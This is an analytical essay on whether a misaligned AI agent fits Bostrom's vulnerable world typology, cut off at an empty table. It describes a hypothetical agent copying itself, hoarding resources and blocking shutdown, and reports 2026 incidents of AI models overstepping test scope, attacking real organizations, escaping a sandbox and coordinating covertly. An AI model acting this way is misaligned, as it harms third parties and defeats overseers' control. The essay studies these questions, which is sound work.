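# Where misaligned AI agents fit in the vulnerable world hypothesis

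## The vulnerable world hypothesis and its four types

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless people first change how they police and govern the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) and sorted the ways a technology could cause such devastation into four types. The types differ mainly in who would do the damage and why. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that pursues its own goals against its builders' wishes doesn't obviously fit any of them, because engineers build it like any other technology, but once running it behaves more like an agent than a tool.

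### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Some have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing, such as nuclear weapons. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom uses "technology" in its broadest sense, which includes ideologies and institutional designs as well as machines. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful technology policy. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

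The urn metaphor is crude, as Bostrom admits. In reality, some inventions bring others with them, and many people compete to draw the balls, rather than one person drawing carefully. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković makes the more basic objection that the urn makes invention look essentially random. He thinks researchers could map the space of possible technologies, find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. This criticism seems fair, especially for technologies that people deliberately set out to build, but it doesn't affect the typology, which concerns what happens after a ball is drawn.

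The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, the world will at some point reach a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for a world order like the present one, and it has three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
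- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations. There are many actors, both individuals and states, with a "wide and recognizably human distribution of motives". Many of them act largely from self-interest. A few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, and Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

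The word "anarchic" therefore covers more than the absence of a world government. Even well-run states fail to prevent some murders, and that small failure would matter far more if one murderer could kill a million people.

The third feature assumes a population with recognizably human motives, which will matter for AI. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) remarks in passing that terms like "governance" and "diverse motivations" might have quite unclear meanings for lifeforms very different from humans, but he then accepts the definition as it stands. The definition therefore leaves unclear how it applies when some actors have other kinds of motives. Nielsen also advises readers to take the hypothesis on its own merits before relating it to artificial superintelligence. This is good advice for the typology too, since none of its stock examples involves AI.

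Civilizational devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. At today's population, 15 per cent is more than a billion people. That percentage is more than double the combined share of the world's population killed by the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. For comparison with the economic threshold, the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and the world economy recovered most of the loss within a few years.

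Bostrom sets this bar below human extinction because he is asking whether staying in the default condition could turn out badly enough to justify drastic remedies, such as pervasive surveillance or strong global governance. A catastrophe could justify those without killing everyone. He also describes a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the outcome must be extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

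Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, devastation is only the default outcome, and people could in principle avoid it by leaving the default condition in time.

### Four ways to be vulnerable

Bostrom illustrates the most familiar type with a counterfactual history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on it turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have followed if a bomb had required only an electric current, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would have failed, because other physicists would have had the same idea, and before long any inventive science student could have built a bomb.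 Some people would have used one out of hatred or for extortion, and some just to see what would happen.

This is the "easy nukes" scenario, the model for a Type-1 vulnerability. In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, members of the apocalyptic residual make civilizational devastation extremely likely. Several hundred people acting separately, each with one bomb, could ruin several hundred cities. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no threat of punishment would deter. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people.

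The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to count as a Type-1 vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, so the technology may not count. It would count if the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, because one success anywhere would be enough, and Bostrom expects that would happen within a few years.

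Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who want mass destruction, would lower the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. This is because how many people it would take to cause the devastation is uncertain. A new weapon might let an average person kill a million people, a hundred million, or everyone, and he treats these orders of magnitude as about equally likely. In many of those cases, half the residual would still be far more than enough to cause it.

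In a Type-2a vulnerability, the reward for destruction changes, though destruction can remain as difficult as before. At the peak in 1986, the two Cold War superpowers had about 70,000 nuclear warheads between them, more than enough to devastate civilization. From the mid-1960s, each also had a reasonably secure second strike, meaning that enough of its weapons, notably those on submarines, would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker. Many nuclear strategists credit this with keeping the standoff stable.

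The "safe first strike" scenario removes that security. In it, submarines are easy to track, a nuclear explosion can destroy other warheads over a much wider radius, and missile launches are very hard to detect. Whichever side fires first comes through relatively unscathed, and the other perishes. Leaders on both sides know this, and know that their rivals know it. A Type-2a vulnerability exists when powerful actors can cause civilization-devastating harm and, in the default condition, face incentives to do so. The danger comes from an incentive strong enough to move normal leaders. If only one in a million leaders would order such a strike, a handful of nuclear states would be little cause for alarm.

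Incentives also drive a Type-2b vulnerability, but each actor can do only slight damage. By definition, a great many actors have an incentive to do it, and the combined effect is civilizational devastation. The stock example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so the world faces a rise of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Each driver or factory contributes a trivial amount of warming, but the total is ruinous. Bostrom adds further bad luck, such as cheaper fossil fuels and no workable way to cool the planet artificially.

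The incentive to take a destructive action can be small. Bostrom imagines an action open to almost everyone that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their annual income, but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent could be enough to tempt that half. If so, even if people became able to resist twice the temptation, 2 per cent of income instead of 1, this would avert disaster only in the narrow range of cases where the saving falls between those two figures.

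The remaining type began as a worry during the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed this. But such calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They had assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. It contributed more than the other isotope did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

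A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk, such that discovering it leads by default to inadvertent devastation. Bostrom gives a clean example called "surprising strangelets", in which a high-energy physics experiment starts a process that destroys the planet by converting ordinary matter into strange matter, an exotic form. Physicists have analysed this possibility and put its chance at practically nothing, but their analysis could have a hidden flaw. The devastation counts as inadvertent only if the people involved would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination, because they believed the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. If rivalry pushes them into a risk they can see, the case belongs to Type-2a.

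### The types side by side

| Type | Who acts | How many are needed | What moves them | What the technology contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 (easy nukes) | Individuals or small groups from the apocalyptic residual | From a single person or team to several hundred, with no coordination | Hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity | Mass destruction within easy reach |
| Type-2a (safe first strike) | States, perhaps with a few other very powerful bodies | One or a few of a small set | Incentives that would sway most leaders, such as fear of an enemy's first strike | A strong reason to use a devastating capability |
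| Type-2b (worse global warming) | Ordinary people and organizations everywhere | A very large number, perhaps half the world | Money, status, comfort, convenience | An attractive action whose small harms add up |
| Type-0 (surprising strangelets) | Normally responsible people who adopt a new technology | None who mean harm | A mistaken belief that the benefits outweigh the costs | A hidden danger in ordinary use |

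Most of this typology classifies actors. Type-1, Type-2a and Type-2b differ clearly in how many people are involved and what those people want. Ćirković puts even more emphasis on actors. He writes that the implications of the hypothesis "revolve around the notion" of the apocalyptic residual, and one of his two proposals is to shrink that group by countering totalitarian ideologies. That emphasis suits Type-1 but not Type-2a or Type-2b, where the difficulty is that people with ordinary motives would do the damage.

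Type-0 does not fit an actor-based reading. Somebody has to switch on the accelerator, but the planet is destroyed because they were wrong about the technology, not because of what they wanted. Bostrom suggests in a note that Type-0 could count as the limiting case of Type-1, in which zero ill-intentioned actors are needed. This keeps the scheme tidy, but a count of zero ill-intentioned actors doesn't explain the destruction, so the explanation has to come entirely from the last column of the table. The usual description of the typology as actor-based is therefore accurate only for the other three types.

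How a vulnerability is classified matters because the remedies differ. Policing good enough to catch every would-be destroyer could stabilize many Type-1 vulnerabilities. It would do little about Type-2a, because the states that run the police have the dangerous incentive. Bostrom thinks only effective global governance would reliably help there. Such governance could also compel every state to do its part against a Type-2b problem. More caution from whoever is about to use the technology would do almost nothing against Type-1 or Type-2b. It could help against Type-0 if less careful people did not follow close behind.

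### An AI takeover as the case to classify

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal over many steps, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. According to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, agents can, for example, create files, act on the web and delegate tasks to other agents with "little to no human oversight".

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in nearly the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a wider definition, under which a system can also be misaligned with the values of a community or of society as a whole. The narrower definition is the useful one here. An AI that helps a terrorist build a weapon is at odds with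 society's values but does what its user wants, and it fits easily into Bostrom's scheme as a Type-1 case, with the terrorist as the actor and the AI as the easy means.

AI systems can acquire goals that nobody intended. Developers train modern systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and cannot fully predict what the systems will learn. The training target may be an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from a sound target. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

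The running case is an extreme example of such a failure. A company trains an AI agent to do useful work. During training, the agent comes to pursue a goal that nobody gave it, and the company's tests do not reveal this. Once in use, the agent copies itself onto computers that the company does not control, gathers money and computing power, and blocks every attempt to shut it down. People permanently lose control of it. As the agent continues to pursue its goal, more than 15 per cent of the world's population dies. Nobody inside or outside the company wanted this or instructed the agent to do any of it.

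The agent in this story copies itself and gathers resources for a reason known as instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and impossible to reach after a shutdown. Uuk and colleagues therefore expect that an agent will gather resources, protect itself and fend off interference if it pursues its goal strongly enough, whatever the goal is. The agent doesn't have to hate people or want power for its own sake, as long as it has a goal that people might interrupt.

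*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that AI "loss of control" typically refers to takeover by capable, misaligned AI systems. Experts disagree about how likely this is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The scenario can be classified before this dispute is settled, since the table also includes strangelets, which physicists give almost no chance of destroying the Earth.

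The four types describe what a technology makes extremely likely, so a freak accident at one careless company would not show that the world is vulnerable. The case therefore also needs the assumption that the outcome is typical. That is, once companies can build agents this capable, and if the default condition persists, one of those agents will sooner or later do what this one did.

With that assumption, the case meets the threshold for devastation and arises by default from a technology, as a black ball must. But it is hard to tell which row of the table the case belongs in, starting with the first column. The engineers acted without meaning harm, and the company acted too, perhaps under pressure from its competitors. However, the agent alone did the copying, gathered resources and resisted shutdown, and its goal was not one of the recognizably human motives that the default condition describes.

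## Deciding whether a misaligned AI is a technology, an actor or both

Bostrom uses the word "actor" in three of his four definitions without stopping to define it, but the definitions only work if actors have certain properties. A Type-1 vulnerability needs people who choose to destroy, and whose motives are unusual compared with everyone else's. Type-2a and Type-2b need actors who would behave differently if the rewards were different. These requirements give three tests for whether something is an actor in his sense:

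- The choice test. Its choices explain the outcome, so an account of the disaster that left them out would miss why it happened.
- The motive test. It has motives that one can compare with those of others, for example by how much destruction it would accept to get what it wants.
- The incentive test. It changes what it does when the rewards, costs or threats it faces change.

An actor should pass the incentive test if it responds to changes in what its actions would achieve, whether or not the police can make use of that. Threats of punishment don't deter the apocalyptic residual, so a test that required deterrability would exclude the people Type-1 is about. These people still respond to other consequences. Someone determined to blow up a city, whatever happens to them, would pick another city on learning that police had surrounded the first, and wouldn't bother with a bomb they knew to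 be a dud. Punishment fails to deter them only because they care about something else more.

The motive test is also looser than it may look, because "recognizably human" describes the population of actors in the default condition as a whole, and a motive can be comparable with human ones without resembling them. If an AI agent wanted only to raise the traffic to a website, one could still ask whether it would accept a billion deaths for that, or what it would take in exchange for stopping.

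None of the tests depends on whether an actor is conscious or morally responsible. The motives Bostrom lists for destroying a city include delusions and mental illness, so the residual contains people whom a court might not hold responsible. He also counts states as actors, though few people think that states are conscious. The main argument for expecting AI systems to seek power assumes that they will have goals and be very good at tasks that are useful for gaining power. As Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini explain in their review *Artificial Intelligence*, it doesn't require them to be conscious, count as persons or have humanlike beliefs and desires. Calling an AI an actor also doesn't settle who is to blame, since a company could be fully liable for what its AI agent did, much as an owner can be liable for what a dog does.

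### Where accounts of agency draw the line

Philosophers and computer scientists define "agent" in many ways, and their definitions differ more over simple machines than over people or firms. A thermostat, a virus, a firm and the AI in the running case illustrate the differences.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" gives the most permissive definition of an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarizes it as the view that something is an agent if people can usefully understand its behaviour as trying to optimize an objective. A firm easily qualifies, because assuming that it wants profit predicts its prices quite well. So does the AI in the running case, because the best way to guess its next move is to ask what would help it reach its goal. But people can also usefully think of a virus as trying to spread, and can describe a thermostat as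 trying to keep a room at 20°C. These descriptions don't show that a virus or a thermostat chooses anything, so the intentional stance is too permissive to serve as the choice test.

Kenton and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the flow perfectly, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, since it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

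Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are therefore:

- if it chooses right, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- if it chooses left, 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

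So the mouse goes right. The experimenter then changes the set-up so that the cheese is on the right only one time in ten. This swaps the chances of finding cheese on each side, so a mouse that has learned of the change, for example through repeated trials, goes left. If the experimenter moved the cheese once without warning, the mouse would go right and miss it, but that wouldn't be evidence against its being an agent. The procedure for finding agents is therefore to change how actions lead to results, let the system learn of the change, and see whether its rule for choosing changes.

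A thermostat fails this test because it wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. It would keep switching the heater on, making a cold room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They don't discuss viruses, but the same reasoning seems to apply. A single virus particle doesn't adapt to a vaccine, but a population of viruses can evolve to evade one, so at most the virus together with natural selection would qualify as an agent.

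This reasoning makes it harder to classify AI systems as agents. Many learn by reinforcement learning, in which a training process rewards certain behaviour and adjusts the system to produce more of it. Kenton and colleagues point out that most such systems would pursue a different policy only if someone retrained them in a different environment. They conclude that the training process is an agent but that the trained system, in general, is not. In the running case, the agent would then be the company's training run, and the AI at large would be more like a very elaborate thermostat.

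That seems wrong for the running case. Kenton and colleagues remark that it is easy to tell humans, for instance in ordinary language, that the consequences of their actions have changed. An AI agent that plans over many steps can take in such news too. If it reads that a cloud provider has begun deleting unpaid accounts, it can pay the bill or move its copies elsewhere, with no retraining. A person who reads the same notice could also be described as a single fixed policy reacting to new information, so that description doesn't show that the agent has failed to adapt. The important thing for Bostrom's types is that behaviour changes when its expected consequences do, as the agent's does here.

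The most demanding standard comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith wants to identify AI systems that could be dangerous, rather than define agency in general. Besides advanced capabilities, he looks for two properties. A system has agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to plan how to reach its objectives and then acts on the plan. It has strategic awareness if that model is reasonably accurate about what it would gain from getting and keeping power over people and its surroundings. A firm has both properties, while a thermostat and a virus have neither. The AI in the running case also has both, since it copies itself and blocks shutdown because it expects these steps to help it reach its objectives.

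Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and contain but isn't *trying* to avoid being cleaned up. The contrast helps with the choice test because physics and the crew's mistakes explain a failed clean-up, while an AI agent that defeats an attempt to shut it down does so partly because it expected the attempt and prepared for it.

| Standard | Thermostat | Virus | Firm | AI in the running case |
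|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can usefully see it as pursuing an objective | Arguably | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| It would adapt if its actions had different effects | Only together with its designers | Only together with natural selection | Yes | Yes, if replanning without retraining counts |
| It plans, and understands what power would bring | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| It passes the choice, motive and incentive tests | No | No | Yes | Yes |

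The virus fails all three tests in the last row. It doesn't weigh spreading against anything else, and nobody can bribe or threaten it. In Bostrom's example of an easily made pathogen, the actors are the five people who make it.

The AI in the running case counts as an actor. The engineers' decisions explain why the agent existed, but not why it copied itself to a particular computer or blocked a particular attempt to switch it off. It has a goal, and we can ask what it would sacrifice for that goal. It would also respond to incentives. It would hide if acting openly led to shutdown attempts, and it might bargain if that got it further than fighting. The threat of prison would not deter it, but a threat to delete its copies could, as long as people were able to carry it out. Once they no longer could, the AI would resemble the apocalyptic residual, in that no punishment would deter it but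 it would still adjust its plans to what it expected to happen.

A misaligned AI's motives could be less strange than the running case suggests. Bales and colleagues discuss an argument by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon that a system with truly general intelligence would reflect on its goals and look for rational and ethical coherence among them, so it might not keep an arbitrary goal. They reply that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such reflection. That seems right, but the motive test doesn't depend on it, because an AI with humanlike motives would only be easier to compare with people.

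The running case passes all of these tests because of how it is set up, and it is an open question whether developers will build systems with goals of this kind. Carlsmith thinks the pressure to do so is strong because such systems are so useful. Bales and colleagues add that goals might also emerge from training on complex tasks without anyone intending them. But they also cite the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that creating advanced AI systems without goals in the relevant sense is both possible and desirable. If developers did that, their systems would fail the motive test and the actors would be whoever used them. The recorded behaviour of AI agents is some evidence about whether AI systems are coming to have such goals.

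### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-developed argument against calling AI an actor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and they reject "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future". They regard electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

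Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests on how technologies come to affect society. Their companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), describes a long causal chain from improvements in AI to social effects, and says that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. People can therefore intervene at many points along the chain. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the important quantity is power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

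This objection is serious in the running case. An AI agent needs money and computers to take over, and it starts with neither. The developer has to release it, a bank has to let it hold an account, and a cloud company has to rent it machines. If each of these decisions was necessary and somebody could have made it differently, human choices would mostly explain the takeover, and the AI would fail the choice test however cleverly it planned.

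Narayanan and Kapoor also say in the guide that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard and requires no scientific breakthroughs. They present their thesis as partly a prescription for how people should treat AI, which gives them another reason to resist the actor label. That label could draw attention away from the company that released a system and make an avoidable disaster look inevitable.

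In 2026 their newsletter acknowledged "mounting evidence" that agents can handle certain kinds of tasks with little or no human help for very long periods. But an agent can work alone for a long time and still have little power over society. They are also wary of drastic remedies like the ones Bostrom considers. The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces an essay in which they lay out the downsides of such intervention.

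The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect very fast progress, doubts that institutions will restrain AI as well as this argument requires. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users of AI, while the most aggressive users will set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a sepsis-prediction tool that performed badly in hospitals as a reason to expect slow adoption in medicine. The AI Futures Project responds with a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions arranging it. It also expects AI companies, which are lightly regulated, to use their own most capable systems early, and expects those systems to help them overcome other obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies. If that is right, a capable enough system could weaken some of the external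 limits on it.

Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that gradual impacts don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. This is fair, since effects can be gradual at first whatever causes them, but it doesn't show that AI is an actor. The objection also only partly applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's position. They recommend that people treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and they say in their guide that they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

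A better reply, based on Bostrom's own definitions, is that every destructive actor in his scheme relies on other people failing to stop them. A terrorist with an easily made nuclear bomb succeeds only because the police cannot watch everyone, and Bostrom includes limited policing in the default condition. The terrorist is still the actor. By the same standard, the banks and cloud companies that fail to stop an AI agent are part of the conditions in which it acts. The AI would fail the choice test only if people kept so much control that its choices made no difference.

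The running case assumes that people lose control of the AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that this is exactly what they dispute. But their disagreement is then mainly about whether such a takeover could happen, and much less about how to classify it if it did. In the guide, they also allow that parts of their framework may eventually need revision, though they think this is too far off to prepare for. They are right to call AI that people do control a tool, and to look for the actors among its users.

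Their warning about where attention goes still holds. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) gives policymakers a practical way to act on it by asking whether a proposal treats humans, human–AI systems or AI systems themselves as the relevant actor. The report defines a threat as intent multiplied by capability. On the normal-technology view, humans supply the intent and AI adds capability, whereas people who expect AI to become an autonomous power think it could eventually supply both.

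The intermediate option, a human–AI system, describes much present-day use, in which a person sets the goal and the AI works out the steps. It doesn't describe the running example, in which the agent stops the company from switching it off, because company and agent share no motive that could explain the result.

### Why the two labels are compatible

Bostrom's vocabulary allows an AI to be both a technology and an actor. He uses "technology" broadly to include any template or procedure that is effective for getting something done, so the word covers much of what states are built from, such as constitutions, tax systems and military chains of command. States are also the typical actors in a Type-2a vulnerability. If something made largely from technology in this sense can be an actor, being made of code and computer chips doesn't disqualify an AI from being one.

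In the case of a state, the technology is a design that any country can copy, such as a professional army under a civilian ministry, and the actor is a particular state with particular rivals. The same distinction works for AI. The technology is the method for building very capable agents, perhaps along with the resulting trained model, and the actor is a running system that pursues a goal. People draw the know-how from the urn and use it to make the AI that takes over.

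However, the difference between a design and an actor is much smaller for AI. Copying a trained model onto another computer and starting it produces a second agent, whereas copying the French constitution doesn't produce a second France. So spreading the technology can itself create more actors.

Bostrom treats AI only as a technology when he touches on this subject. In a note about a race to develop machine superintelligence, the key actors are the developers, who may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing their lead to someone less careful. This describes the moment of launch reasonably well, but it leaves open what the AI might do afterwards.

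An obvious weakness of the comparison with states is that states act through people, who give orders and carry them out or refuse to. Bostrom's notes on nuclear weapons show how much this can matter. He cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that, for a significant part of the Cold War, the United States delegated the authority to launch nuclear weapons several levels down the chain of command. Still more officers had the physical ability to launch without the authority. During the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. At that point, it would have been misleading to name "the Soviet Union" as the actor that might start a nuclear war. Calling a state an actor is shorthand for its members, and it works when they mostly act together. A sceptic could object that an AI has no members.

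The difference between human organizations and AIs matters most for motives. Carlsmith classes nations and corporations as human agents because humans are a central part of them. He notes that human abilities constrain these organizations, and human values guide them, in ways that would not apply to fully non-human corporations. This helps explain why Bostrom can speak of recognizably human motives in states as well as in individuals. Governments fear attack and want status partly because the people who run them do. So the comparison with states gives no reason to think an AI would respond to the same incentives as a government.

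On the choice test, this difference strengthens the AI's claim to be an actor. In principle, the motives of the people who made the decision could explain almost anything a state does. Nobody's motives explain what the AI does in the running case in that way. The engineers didn't choose its goal, nobody ordered the copying, and the people who tried to switch it off wanted the opposite of what happened. The AI's goal has a cause in its training, but people's motives also have causes, in their genes and upbringing, and are still motives. If a state counts as an actor even though its members' choices could explain what it does, an AI has at least as good a claim when nobody else's choices could explain what it does.

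The answer can change over time, as it can for a firm that hands one decision after another to AI agents, starting with its prices and ending with its strategy. At first, its managers' motives explain what the firm does. By the end they may explain very little, although there was no particular day when the firm stopped being a human organization. The AI in the running case changes in the same way, but faster. While it does the work it was built for and the company could still switch it off, the company's choices account for most of its effects, and describing it as a technology leaves out little except the hidden goal. Once it runs on computers that the company doesn't control, its own choices account for most of what happens next.

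## Testing the actor label on AI agents of 2025 and 2026

The AI in the running case passes the choice, motive and incentive tests because the story gives it a goal and the ability to plan. Real AI agents may not have either. In 2026, several of them broke into the computers of organizations unrelated to their tasks, and investigators published detailed accounts of what the agents did and wrote at each step. These events are evidence about whether present-day systems are actors, but not about whether a vulnerability exists, because none of them came close to civilizational devastation.

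### Four break-ins during security tests

The best-documented cases involve Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Anthropic disclosed three on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It added a fourth in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also examines the first three in much more depth.

All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet within reach. The instructions also set no limits on where to look for the flag. The four incidents took up seven runs, each with a single model working alone for roughly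 10 to 34 hours:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository so that its fictional target would install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it instead. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and attacked it, in four separate runs. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded user records and deleted an account.
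- An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the target, broke into an unrelated organization's system, and stopped after recognizing a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and also broke into a third party's machine.

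Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other runs, and found no other case as severe. Only 9.2 million of them showed possible signs of internet access, so models had the opportunity to do something similar in far fewer than 481 million runs.

### A misconfigured tool or a reckless agent

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said it had seen no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The models had orders to attack something, false information about where they were, and an open connection that nobody knew about. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had called an earlier incident at OpenAI more of a containment story than an attacker story, and his *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* drew the same lessons from Anthropic's disclosure. On this reading, people's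 mistakes explain the break-ins, and the models fail the choice test.

In September, Anthropic withdrew part of this explanation, saying that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had taken the results that Mythos 5 received from outside systems during its run and shown them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1 per cent as signs of a real system in its written reasoning. It had treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the rest were real. In one step, it wrote that uploading the package to the real repository would be a real attack and not okay, and then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

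Anthropic now attributes the incidents to the open connection and to two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

It is hard to tell whether Mythos 5 really believed the internet was a simulation. Anthropic's researchers looked at the model's internal activity, and in 44 of the 234 steps where its reasoning mentioned a simulation, one of their tools picked up a sign that the environment was real. They treat this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false readings.

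But whether the models count as actors doesn't depend on the answer. If a guard shoots someone while believing that the gun is loaded with blanks, the guard has made a terrible mistake, but the guard's decision still explains the shooting. Even the July account explained the models' behaviour by what they were trying to do and what they took to be true, which is how people normally explain what an actor does.

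The tool reading would be much stronger if any model would have done the same thing in the same position. Anthropic gave nine models the records of three incidents up to a decisive step and let each model choose what to do next. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package, it held back in about 23 per cent of replays, while the newer Claude Opus 5 held back every time. But on the research model's record, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 usually did. Each replay covers a single step after a history that another model usually wrote, so the replays can't rank the models reliably. They do show that the instructions and the open connection, which were the same for all nine models, didn't determine the outcome.

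Anthropic's decisions explain some of the difference between models. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one practised on tasks that taught it to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the version without this training much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now regards leaving out the training as a mistake. A full account of the incident has to include that choice, just as a full account of a person's actions may include their upbringing, but it also has to explain the model's own conduct.

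Two other incidents fit the tool reading less well, because neither resulted from an accidental opening. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a security test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

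In the incident that McKerchar called a containment story, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, helped investigate. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorized. Better containment might have stopped the agents, but weak containment doesn't explain why they organized an attack.

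A difference in behavior between models isn't enough to show choice, because two thermostats with different settings behave differently in the same room. What a model does must also depend on what it learns about its situation.

### What changed the models' behaviour

Anthropic's researchers edited what the models had just seen at chosen points in the incident records, then reran the models from those points to find out what they were responding to. Kenton and colleagues propose a similar procedure for finding agents.

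| Model | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
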